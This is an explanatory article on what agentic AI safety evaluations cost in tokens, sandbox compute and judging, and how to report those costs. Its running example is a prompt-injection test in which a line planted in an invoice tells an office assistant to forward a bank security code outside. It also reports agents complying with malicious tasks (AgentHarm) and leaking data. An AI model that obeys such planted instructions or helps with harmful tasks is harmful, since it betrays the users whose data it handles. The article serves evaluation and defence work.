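# What agentic safety evaluations cost in tokens and sandbox compute, and how to report it

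## What an agentic safety evaluation consists of and what is paid for

An agentic safety evaluation is a test in which an AI model works through a task over several steps, using tools such as an email client or a command line, and evaluators score whether it behaved safely. The older kind of safety test, the chat suite, is a set of prompts that the model answers once each, in text. Evaluators moved beyond it because a model that talks safely may still act unsafely. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave leading models openly malicious multi-step tasks, and many models complied without any jailbreaks, the trick prompts that attackers use to get around safety training.

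Agentic evaluations cost more than those in which a model answers once, because a model that takes many steps sends and receives far more text and its tools need somewhere to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and observed that agents differ widely in cost and that evaluations rarely report it. People disagree about how to report it. Some want a dollar figure beside every score, while others prefer tokens and machine time, which do not change when a provider changes its prices. Some also hold that a spending limit should not influence a safety result at all. Judging between these views requires knowing what the money pays for.

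### A prompt and a task

To test whether a model will help steal a bank security code, an evaluator using a chat suite might ask it to write an email that tricks a colleague into handing over the code. The whole test is one reply from the model, which a grader marks as help or refusal.

In the agentic version the model is an office assistant, and the user asks for something harmless: put the due dates of today's two invoices in the calendar. The model has tools for listing, reading and sending mail and for adding calendar events. The evaluator has planted a line in the second invoice that tells the assistant to forward the bank's security code to an outside address. Such a planted instruction is a prompt injection. The test then goes like this:

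1. The test software fills an inbox, sets up an empty calendar, and sends the model the user's request with a description of each tool.
2. The model answers with a tool call, here a request to list the inbox. The software executes it and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model works from.
3. The model opens the first invoice, then the second, and so meets the planted line.
4. It forwards the code or ignores the line. Either way it adds two events to the calendar and reports that it has finished.
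5. The software inspects the result. Are both dates in the calendar, and did any message go to the outside address?

If the assistant ignores the planted line, the test takes six model replies (one to list, two to read, two to add events and one to report), whereas the chat test took one.

The score depends on the state of the inbox and calendar, regardless of what the assistant reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The calendar check is needed because an assistant that did nothing would pass the security check. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure only unsafe behavior, so they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that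 refuses everything.

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter on average than an English word. Input tokens, which the customer sends, are cheaper than output tokens, which the model generates. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a million output tokens cost $75 with the first and 40 cents with the second. A rollout with the same token counts would cost at least 150 times as much on Claude Opus 4.1.

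A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task. The agent is a model plus its scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code around it. In AgentHarm the scaffold is a plain loop that feeds each tool's output back to the model; other scaffolds are large programs in their own right. The harness is the software that starts the environments, runs the agent, records usage and scores the outcome. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which invites confusion.)

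A run is one pass by one agent through all the tasks in a benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses the word this way, but *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on old Windows software, uses it for a single rollout. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning can therefore misjudge a price "per run" by a factor of hundreds.

Some outcomes need a judge, a language model that reads the record of a rollout and scores it. The email task doesn't need one because a few lines of code can search the sent folder. Andriushchenko and colleagues score mostly with code and use a judge only for narrow questions, such as whether an email requests a passport in the right name.

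### Four ways of supplying the tools

A sandbox is the isolated environment where tool calls take effect, so that harmful actions don't hurt anyone. Its hosting cost depends largely on how it is built.

The cheapest option is a mocked function, a short piece of code inside the harness that returns what a real service might. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses mocked functions to test for prompt injection. Its office environment is a set of Python objects for an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, and the tools are functions that read or change those objects. When the agent stops, one check determines whether the final state meets the user's goal, and another whether it meets the attacker's. The benchmark has four such environments with 74 tools in total, and all their data fit into 136 kilobytes.

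AgentHarm's 104 tools are simpler because they change nothing. Its simulated dark-web search returns two fixed site addresses if the query contains the word "passport", and otherwise returns a message saying it found none. Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that this makes the tasks easier and less realistic, and that a score is therefore only a proxy for harm.

Mocked tools can still take a lot of work to build. *ClawsBench* (2026), a safety and capability test for office agents, imitates Gmail, Slack and three other services, each with its own database. Its developers compared the imitations with recorded responses from real accounts, and had to fix 11 recurring classes of bugs and document 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

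ToolEmu (Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tools' code with a language model. GPT-4 receives each tool call and writes the output the tool might have returned, for 311 tools across 144 test cases. Li and colleagues put the time at about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in real sandboxes. The evaluator rents no machine for the tools but pays for simulator tokens at every tool call. The results are also less reliable, because human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified as real-world risks.

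Simulating tools with a model has a worse defect in prompt injection tests, because the planted line also passes through the simulator. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it might fool the simulator, or the model that does the scoring, along with the agent. Researchers are still measuring how well a model can simulate working tools. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this on 400 samples from 167 environments, with correct answers obtained by executing code.

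An agent's tool calls actually execute inside a container, an isolated compartment on a shared machine with its own files and programs, so the agent can run commands and delete files there. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gives its agent a Unix shell, a file system, a Python interpreter and a web browser. Copies of real websites run in local containers so that nothing the agent posts reaches the internet. Language models play the people the agent deals with, and the evaluator pays for their tokens too. The evaluator also pays for processor time and memory for as long as each container is running.

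A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its operating system. Agents that work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard usually need one. *LegacyWorld*, which measures capability and not safety, starts a fresh Windows machine for each rollout, allows the agent up to 900 seconds, and discards all changes afterwards. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a setup that starts a separate cloud machine for each task in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Safety tests have also adopted this arrangement. *OSGuard* (2026) cites OS-Harm, which studies misuse and injection in OSWorld-style environments. Evaluators pay for the machine while it boots, waits for the model to reply, and resets.

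Few published safety benchmarks use containers. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues classify, 34 use isolated tool interfaces short of a container, 4 use containers, 1 uses live systems and 1 uses simulated tools. The classification is not fully reliable, since it lists AgentDojo under containers although AgentDojo's own paper describes Python functions. Li and colleagues also report that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behavior than simpler ones that test similar risks. They compared different benchmarks with different tasks, so the environment may not be the whole cause. Still, an evaluator who saves money by using a simpler sandbox may get results that make the agent look safer.

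### The cost identity

For one agent on one benchmark, the whole bill is:

**cost = tasks × repetitions × (model tokens at their prices + paid tools + sandbox hours at their rate + judge tokens at their prices) + fixed costs of building and staff**

The bracket stands for the average rollout, since rollouts differ in length.

Safety tests tend to multiply the number of cases to run. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which makes 629 security cases. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running the 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and that running the 97 user tasks without an attack cost $4.

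Evaluators need to repeat runs because an agent may act differently each time. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Rare harms take more runs to detect. If an attack works in one rollout out of twenty, an evaluator needs 14 rollouts for an even chance of seeing it once.

Model tokens accumulate because each call resends the conversation so far, with part of it billed at a discount. Tool costs include search services that charge by the query and, in a test like ToolEmu, the simulator's tokens. Judging can also be a large expense. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, Hugging Face puts judging at $1,320 for 20 papers, on top of about $8,000 for the agent's model calls.

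The fixed costs are mostly people's time. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they had a shared harness. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote every AgentHarm task by hand and had a second person review it.

For a chat suite, the paid-tool and sandbox terms are zero or close to it. The judge term is small because the judge reads only one reply per prompt, and it is zero if the suite scores with code. The cost therefore depends mainly on the number of prompts, the tokens used and the price per token.

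Invented token counts illustrate the difference between the two tests of the stolen code. Both the agent and the judge use Claude Haiku 4.5 prices, which *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) records as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The judge reads 500 tokens and writes 10 for the chat reply, and reads 6,000 and writes 200 for the email task. The last column adds ten minutes on a virtual machine at $0.21 an hour, the rate in *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of training environments for computer-use agents.

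| | Chat prompt | Email task, mocked tools | Email task, virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input tokens | 100 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Model output tokens | 200 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Model cost | $0.0011 | $0.0375 | $0.0375 |
| Sandbox | none | about zero | $0.0350 |
| Judge | $0.0006 | $0.0070 | $0.0070 |
| One rollout or reply | $0.0017 | $0.0445 | $0.0795 |
| 100 tasks, 5 repetitions | $0.83 | $22.25 | $39.75 |

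With these numbers the agentic test costs 27 times as much as the chat test, and the virtual machine nearly doubles the bill again. (An agent that worked from screenshots would use a different number of tokens, which the table ignores.)

A large chat suite can still be expensive. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 sets of prompts covering question answering, summarization, toxicity, bias and disinformation. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation, but its cost records are unusually complete. Evaluating each model behind a paid API cost between $85 and $10,926, and evaluating each open model took between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours.

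The $85 figure is a poor guide to the low end because it is for a code model that received only about 60,000 queries. The text models with a paid interface each received about 600,000 queries and cost at least $168. A query averaged about 700 tokens and cost less than two cents even on the most expensive model, so the large bills came from the number of queries and the price per token. Two OpenAI models, davinci and ada, each processed about 422 million tokens, but davinci cost $8,440 and ada cost $169. Liang and colleagues report a total of $38,001 for the paid interfaces, although their figures for the individual models add up to $43,230. AgentDojo's security cases cost more than five cents each on GPT-4o, but the total was $35 because there were only 629 of them.

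## Why an agent run uses more tokens than a chat test

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must resend the opening prompt at every step, along with everything the agent has written or read since, whereas a chat test sends its prompt only once. For example, after an agent lists an inbox, the call in which it chooses an email to open must include the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the first tool call and the list that came back. The next call includes all of this plus the text of the email.

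In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict research outcomes, such as which of four new papers would collect the most citations. Each model answered the same questions once from the prompt alone and once as an agent that could search a folder of older papers with a command line and Python. The agent runs often used ten to a hundred times as many tokens as the prompt-only runs.

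### How the history adds up

Suppose the opening prompt has P tokens and each step adds d new ones, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + d, the third P + 2d, and call number n sends P + (n − 1)d. Over n calls that makes:

**total input = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2**

The first term grows in line with the number of steps, and the second roughly with its square.

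An agent with a 3,000-token prompt that adds 1,000 tokens per step sends 900,000 input tokens over 40 steps. Repeating the prompt accounts for 120,000 of these and repeating the history for 780,000. That is 3,000 times the size of a 300-token chat question. Doubling the run to 80 steps raises the total to 3.4 million, nearly four times as much. Repeated history adds much less in short tasks. The email assistant's 30,000 input tokens fit the same formula with six calls, a 3,000-token prompt and 800 new tokens per step, and the prompt makes up more than half of them.

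A long tool output also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives, because the harness sends it again at every later step. If the agent opens a 5,000-token web page at step 2 of 40, the harness sends that page 38 times, for a total of 190,000 tokens. If the agent opens the same page at step 39, the harness sends it only once.

Real rollouts are less regular. One command may return a line and the next a whole log file, and some scaffolds cut or summarize old steps to keep the history short.

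### Prompt caching

Most of those 900,000 tokens are repeats, which providers charge less for. While a model processes a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate results. If the next request starts with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the stored results and bills those tokens as cache reads. Some providers also charge extra for cache writes, which store the results for new tokens. For Claude Haiku 4.5, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* lists cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price and five-minute cache writes at 1.25 times that price.

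Those rates change the cost of the 40-step example considerably. The harness writes each token to the cache once, for a total of 42,000: 3,000 for the prompt and 1,000 for each of the 39 later calls. The other 858,000 input tokens are cache reads.

- Writes: 42,000 × 1.25 = 52,500
- Reads: 858,000 × 0.1 = 85,800
- Total: 138,300 tokens' worth at the normal price

Caching therefore removes about 85% of the input cost. The agent run still costs about 460 times as much as the 300-token chat question, which doesn't benefit from caching because the evaluator sends it only once. The squared term in the formula also remains, though at a tenth of the price, so going from 40 steps to 80 still triples the discounted bill.

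The caching discount applies only to the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier prompt, starting from the first token. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of the prompt, or changes the list of tools partway through a run, loses the cache for everything after the change. Summarizing old steps has the same effect, although the shorter history may make up for it.

Caches also expire. If a tool call takes longer than five minutes, as a large software build can, the next model call has to write the whole history to the cache again. One such lapse halfway through the example, before call 21, adds the equivalent of 25,300 tokens to the discounted bill, an increase of 18%. If every tool call took that long, all 900,000 tokens would be written at the higher rate, and the run would be billed for the equivalent of 1,125,000 tokens, more than without caching.

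### Two published records

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices, a skill that attackers could misuse. The agent receives only the flaw's catalogue number. It must find the device's software, unpack it, get it to run outside the device and trigger the flaw. Five models tried 30 flaws three times each, for a total of 450 rollouts. The 369 rollouts with complete usage logs averaged 3.2 million tokens, 48 assistant messages and $0.89 each.

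If each assistant message is one model call and the opening prompt is again 3,000 tokens, the formula gives that total when each step adds about 2,700 new tokens. The models wrote only about 470 tokens per message, so most of the growth would be tool output. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since rollouts vary in length and the long ones raise the average disproportionately. He and colleagues found in the logs that most of the tokens were cache reads of the growing history, which supports the general picture.

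The $0.89 average understates the cost of a rollout on a paid model because two of the five models were free and counted as $0. The 202 rollouts on the three paid models cost an average of $1.63 each.

The logged cost for Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports the caching arithmetic. The model averaged 4.15 million input tokens, including 81,000 cache writes, and 26,000 output tokens, at a logged cost of $1.92. Assuming prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with the same cache rates as Haiku, cache writes come to about $0.30, cache reads to $1.22 and output to $0.39. The total is within a cent of the logged average. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost nearly $13.

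The second record comes from much shorter rollouts. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes 4,047 sessions in which an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in its own container. The researchers planted an attack, such as a tampered tool or a poisoned file, in many of the sessions and recorded what the agent's processes did. Half the sessions lasted less than nine seconds. The paper reports the number of tokens in each billing class, which few studies do.

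| Token class | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Bill with caching | Bill without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0.5 | $1.00 | $0.5 | $0.5 |
| Cache writes | 43.3 | $1.25 | $54.1 | $43.3 |
| Cache reads | 938.0 | $0.10 | $93.8 | $938.0 |
| Output | 3.1 | $5.00 | $15.5 | $15.5 |
| Total | 984.9 | | $163.9 | $997.3 |

We calculated the last column from the paper's token counts and rates; the paper reports only the bill of about $164. Caching cut the bill to a sixth of the uncached cost. A reader given only the total of 985 million tokens, without the split, could not tell which of the two amounts was paid, and a leaderboard that ignores cache discounts would show the higher one. Output made up 0.3% of the tokens but 9% of the actual bill.

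Sessions also appear to have shared a cache. An average session wrote about 10,700 tokens to the cache and read 232,000 from it. A session that could read only what it had written would have needed more than 20 further calls to read that many, and sessions lasted 15 seconds on average. More likely, one session stored the agent's long instructions and tool descriptions, and others running at about the same time read them at the low rate. If so, an evaluator who ran the same sessions an hour apart would pay more for identical work.

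In the short sessions, the fixed prompt probably accounts for most of the input, so a scaffold with fewer or shorter tool descriptions would reduce token use. In ReproBench, most of the input is history, so trimming long tool outputs would save more than shortening the tool descriptions.

### Tokens that other models use

An agent run often uses more than one model. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies customer-service agents that change flight bookings and shop orders and must follow rules such as checking the customer's identity first. A second language model plays the customer. It also takes the conversation so far as input for each reply, so its token use grows the same way as the agent's.

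Sah and colleagues count the customer's tokens separately and publish only the agent's. They argue that the customer's use depends on the number of conversational turns, not on how the agent works internally. Omitting the customer's tokens is reasonable when comparing agent designs whose conversations are equally long, but a budget needs to include them. The agent also uses more tokens than the published count shows, because the count leaves out tool descriptions that the server adds to the prompt.

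Token use rises further when a verifier checks each proposed action before the agent may carry it out. On the airline tasks, a plain agent using the model GPT-OSS-20B made 11.6 model calls and used 32,500 tokens per rollout. Adding a planner and a verifier given the airline's rules raised this to 25.0 calls and 90,100 tokens. Tokens rose more than calls did (2.8 times against 2.2) because the plans and verdicts were also added to the history. Caching would help less than the number of calls suggests, because the three roles start from different instructions and the provider can't reuse the planner's stored prompt for the verifier. The extra tokens did little to improve safety, and in every configuration fewer than 6% of rollouts finished the task without breaking a rule.

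A judge normally runs after the rollout. In the 40-step example, the finished transcript is 43,000 tokens long, and a judge that makes one call reads it once. That is only 5% of the agent's 900,000 input tokens, but the judge is reading the transcript for the first time, so those tokens are billed at full price. After discounts, the agent's input is billed as the equivalent of 138,300 full-price tokens, so a judge with the same prices adds almost a third to the input bill.

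Some judges make several calls per transcript. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, compared one of these, AgentRx, with their own LiteTrajEval. Both look for the step where a failed rollout went wrong. LiteTrajEval uses fixed rules to shorten the transcript to at most 50,000 characters, then calls the judge once. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both, assessing 73 rollouts cost $2.46 with AgentRx and $0.42 with LiteTrajEval.

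The cheaper method also agreed more closely with human reviewers. On the larger of two sets of rollouts, it located 83% of the failures that people had marked to within three steps, compared with 45% for AgentRx. Every rollout had failed, so the comparison does not measure how often either method would raise a false alarm.

Copying LiteTrajEval's shortening rules is risky for a safety evaluation because they first cut tool outputs that contain no warnings or errors. An agent that emails a password to a stranger may produce no error. LiteTrajEval would keep the tool call but might drop the earlier output that showed where the password came from.

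Repeated judging can cost more than running the agent. In the study of 4,047 sessions, code decided whether each attack had worked, and the researchers then tested how well language models could detect the attacks from the records. Three models gave 211,386 answers, using different instructions and different parts of the evidence. The models read 1.6 billion tokens and cost about $288, compared with $164 for the agent. Each answer cost about a seventh of a cent, but the models gave about 52 answers per session.

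Failed requests are harder to trace. Repeating a request takes more tokens late in a rollout, since call 40 in the example sends 42,000 tokens and call 1 sends only 3,000. If the whole rollout crashes, the evaluator pays for the steps already taken and then for the rerun. Published totals often omit this spending. The $288 for judging excludes failed requests and retries. In ReproBench, 81 of the 450 rollouts broke off because of provider errors, timeouts and similar problems and left no logs, so the total omits whatever they used.

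Many models also reason in text before they answer, and providers bill that text as output even when they don't show it to the customer. At Haiku's prices, one output token costs as much as reading 50 tokens from the cache. He et al. include reasoning in their output counts because the provider's usage records list it. Sah et al. recomputed their counts from saved messages, so those counts include reasoning only if the logs saved it.

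Phan and colleagues found that, on the larger set of rollouts, DeepSeek-v3.2 with reasoning turned off wrote an average of 355 tokens per assessment. The later DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote 2,321 from almost the same amount of input, and reasoning is probably the main cause of the difference.

### What a step limit saves

Because the history grows with every step, halving the step limit should cut token use by more than half. Ye and colleagues' results can test this, because they ran the same 11 models with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. They report tokens "per run" without saying how many questions a run covers, so the growth across each row below is more informative than the amounts. The first row gives the formula's prediction for an agent that always reaches the limit, with a 3,000-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens per step.

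| | Tokens at 15 messages (millions) | At 30 | At 50 | Growth from 15 to 50 | Accuracy at 15 and at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.15 | 0.53 | 1.38 | 9.2× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.57 | 8.18 | 14.95 | 5.8× | 16.7%, 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 6.60 | 12.88 | 5.6× | 8.4%, 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.61 | 5.22 | 8.92 | 3.4× | 27.2%, 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.51 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 1.4× | 17.9%, 40.1% |
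| GPT-5.1 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.2× | 26.7%, 45.0% |

The Claude models' token use grew by much more than the 3.3-fold increase in the limit, as the formula predicts for agents that keep using the steps they are allowed. The GPT models' token use barely grew, probably because they usually answered before they reached the limit. A limit of 30 messages instead of 50 would have nearly halved the tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and saved none for GPT-5.2.

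Models that used more tokens were not necessarily more accurate. With a limit of 50 messages, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 and used about a tenth of the tokens. The total API bill for the study was $121 for GPT-5.1 and $1,782 for Claude Opus 4.5. Most models did lose accuracy under the tightest limit, though. Claude Opus 4.5 was right less than half as often with 15 messages as with 50.

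A limit cuts off some wasted effort. Ye and colleagues had a judge examine 1,759 rollouts, of which 504 had run out of messages before giving an answer. The judge attributed more than half of these 504 to looping, in which the agent repeats searches or fixes without making progress. A low token count can mean that the agent gave up. GPT-5.5 averaged four minutes and 1.2 million tokens in ReproBench, which He and colleagues attribute to the agent abandoning difficult tasks early. In a safety test, a refusal also shortens the rollout.

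Other evaluators limit the length of the history instead of the number of steps, but an agent can send far more tokens in total than that limit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) defines its budget as the length of the input that the next call would send. With the prompt and step size used above, an agent reaches a budget of 64,000 tokens after 62 calls, having sent 2.1 million tokens in total. By the time it reaches 128,000, it has sent 8.3 million.

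When agents were made to continue until they had used up each budget, the benefit of continuing usually faded. On search tasks, the model Qwen3-235B improved significantly up to 112,000 tokens, but not from there to 128,000. By the formula, that last increase alone would take 1.9 million input tokens, nearly as many as the entire rollout with the 64,000 budget.

An agent can exceed a budget that is set only in its instructions. He et al. wrote a budget of $5 per rollout into the agent's instructions. The average cost stayed far below that, but the most expensive rollout cost $8.58 with GPT-5.5 and $10.86 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. To guarantee a ceiling, the harness has to track spending and stop the rollout at the limit.

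## The case for publishing dollar costs beside scores

Agents often score higher when they are allowed more steps or attempts, so a ranking by accuracy alone can't show whether the top agent is better designed or just had more money spent on it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) concluded from this in *AI Agents That Matter* that agent evaluations must control for cost, and that anyone choosing an agent to deploy needs the cost in dollars. Several of them later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which shows a dollar figure next to each score.

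### Buying a score with retries

Because a model's answers vary, retrying sometimes turns a failure into a success. An agent that can check its answers can keep trying until one passes. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

In April 2024 they tested how far this explained the scores of well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. An agent may run its code on the example tests that come with each problem, but separate tests determine its score. They compared three published agents that had elaborate designs with much simpler methods. They ran every agent five times and averaged the results, some of which are below.

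| Agent | What it does when the code fails an example test | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Nothing; it makes one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | Asks GPT-4 again, up to five attempts | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | The same, with more randomness in later attempts | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | Moves through four models, from a cheap one up to GPT-4 | 85.0% | $0.27 |
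| Reflexion with GPT-4 | Has the model reflect on the error before trying again | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | Has the model debug the code | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | Searches among alternative versions of the code | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming did as well as LDB (the gap of 0.1 percentage points is less than one problem) and cost less than half as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. The papers that introduced the three agents did not present cost as a main result, so their readers could not have seen these differences in cost.

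Some later summaries overstate the result. Hugging Face reports a 50-fold saving over all three agents, but that figure fits only LATS. A version of LDB that used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for debugging scored 91.0% and cost $2.19, less than warming did.

The models in this comparison are now long out of date, and elaborate reasoning has since proved worth paying for in some cases. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) add in the journal version that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, outperforms GPT-4o with retries and reflection even after accounting for the extra computation. Without a record of cost, nobody could have known whether retries would have produced the same improvement.

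Developers can also use cost figures to design cheaper agents. Kapoor and colleagues used a search program to choose the examples in the prompt of an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia, aiming for both high accuracy and a short prompt. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost per question by 53% compared with the standard methods, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the $2.71 cost of the search after about 1,275 questions.

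### Science and procurement

Kapoor and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold computing power equal, rather than dollar cost, when a researcher wants to know which change in training data or architecture made a model better. Dollar cost is a poor measure for this purpose because prices tend to fall over time, and a large company may be able to charge less than a small one for reasons unrelated to the model's design.

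A company choosing an agent for a product needs to know what it will pay, so a measurement that changes with prices is useful to it. Technical substitutes for price can mislead. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart comparing models by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, the earlier Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company, Anyscale, charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B.

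Because prices change, publishing token counts along with dollar costs lets readers recalculate the total at current rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends publishing both.

A benchmark's bill is a good guide to the cost of deployment only if the benchmark uses the system as customers will. NovelQA, a test of about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, sends each novel to the model once with all its questions. Run this way, GPT-4 cost $99.80. A version that retrieved only short passages cost $52.80, and both answered about 68% correctly. Real readers ask one question at a time. Sending the whole novel with every question would have cost about $2,590, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that retrieval would then be more than 20 times cheaper, not merely half the price. (Prompt caching would narrow the gap today for questions that arrive in quick succession.)

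The same problem affects safety tests. Agents may refuse many of the tasks in an attack benchmark early on, so its average rollout may cost far less than an ordinary task. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) separates the evaluation budget, which covers trying out agents, from the deployment budget, which covers using the chosen one. The cost of a safety benchmark belongs to the evaluation budget, so a buyer also needs the cost of ordinary tasks to estimate the deployment budget.

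### How to build a Pareto frontier

Once evaluators have both numbers, they can find the agents worth considering. An agent is dominated if another is at least as accurate and no more expensive, and is strictly better on one of the two. The agents that remain form the Pareto frontier. Suppose four agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Agent | Cost of the run | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
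|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 40 | $0.25 |
| B | $40 | 50 | $0.80 |
| C | $50 | 45 | $1.11 |
| D | $60 | 80 | $0.75 |

An agent is on the frontier if it solves more tasks than every cheaper agent. The frontier here is A, B and D. C is excluded because B solves more tasks for less money.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an agent must also beat any mixture of two others. A customer could send a random 40% of tasks to A and the other 60% to D. That would cost $40 and solve 64 tasks on average, whereas B solves 50 for the same money, so B is off the frontier too. By this rule, GPT-4 used by itself is off the frontier in the HumanEval comparison, because a mixture of escalation and warming would score higher at the same price.

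The last column is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, which *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that buy AI from several providers, calls cost-of-pass. Ranking agents by this measure alone puts A first, although it fails 60 tasks out of 100. A buyer who needs at least 75 successes has to choose D, and can see this only from the separate figures for cost and accuracy. Cost-of-pass also assumes that the only consequence of a failure is paying for another attempt, which is untrue if the failed attempt sent a bank's security code to a stranger.

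An agent can also land on a frontier drawn from raw scores by chance. B's lead of ten tasks over A might disappear in a second run. Using the leaderboard's data, Srinivasan and Menzies compared each frontier agent with the next more expensive one and found that the difference in score was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 27 of 35 cases.

### Who can afford to check a result

The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on shared standards for AI evaluation, argues for attention to cost because it limits independent testing. In its April 2026 post for Hugging Face, it says that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists who try to test leading agents now run out of money before they run into technical obstacles. A full PaperBench evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500. A study that a researcher might publish, comparing six models with three runs each, would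 cost more than $150,000. If only the companies that build the models can pay for such tests, outsiders have to take the companies' results on trust.

OpenAI made a reduced version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the original. The reduced version skips executing the agent's code and costs about $4,200.

Publishing the cost makes this barrier visible, since a university group that reads "$9,500" knows whether it could afford to repeat the test. It can also show that a test is affordable. Running all of AgentDojo's security cases cost about $35, so few outsiders could have cited the price as a reason not to repeat them.

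The coalition proposes that evaluators share full records in a common format, because laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for overlapping runs. If a laboratory released its rollouts, an outsider could rescore them, paying only for the judge. This would catch scoring errors, but it would not reveal whether the laboratory had released rollouts selectively.

Evaluators also face barriers other than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 agent test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the reports don't record it running any models. The institutes that led each test ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs in any of the three tests, so national income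 can't be the whole explanation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes other obstacles, including developers who limit what evaluators may learn about a model or give them very little time.

Free credits also make it harder to tell what an evaluation costs. OpenAI and Google gave credits to the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and Adan and colleagues describe several African projects that depended on credits from providers. An evaluator with credits may pay almost nothing, but may be unable to repeat the work when the credits expire. Someone planning a replication needs to know the full price and who paid it.

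### Applying the case to safety tests

Most of this argument comes from capability tests. Kapoor and colleagues experimented with programming and question answering, and drew other examples from web tasks. In their blog summary, *New paper*, they call for cost control in all agent evaluation, which would include safety tests, but they don't discuss safety tests separately. The most direct statement about safety is one line on the leaderboard's website, which lists safety researchers among its intended users and offers them information on what agents can do in "real-world safety threats and their associated costs". The EvalEval Coalition names safety institutes among those who can't afford to test, but the prices it quotes are mainly for capability benchmarks.

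In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who chooses a model by its safety score. They ask that the score come with an account of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models it covers. They do not include cost, so the argument that buyers need it too is an extension of theirs. A safer configuration can be much more expensive.

In *The Verifier Tax*, a planner and a verifier multiplied the airline agent's token use by 2.8. If they multiplied the email assistant's model cost of $0.0375 per task by the same factor, the bill for 10,000 tasks would rise from $375 to $1,050. If the verifier also reduced leaks from 20 to 5, each prevented leak would cost $45. A buyer can compare that figure with the damage a leak would do, but needs both the safety score and the bill to calculate it.

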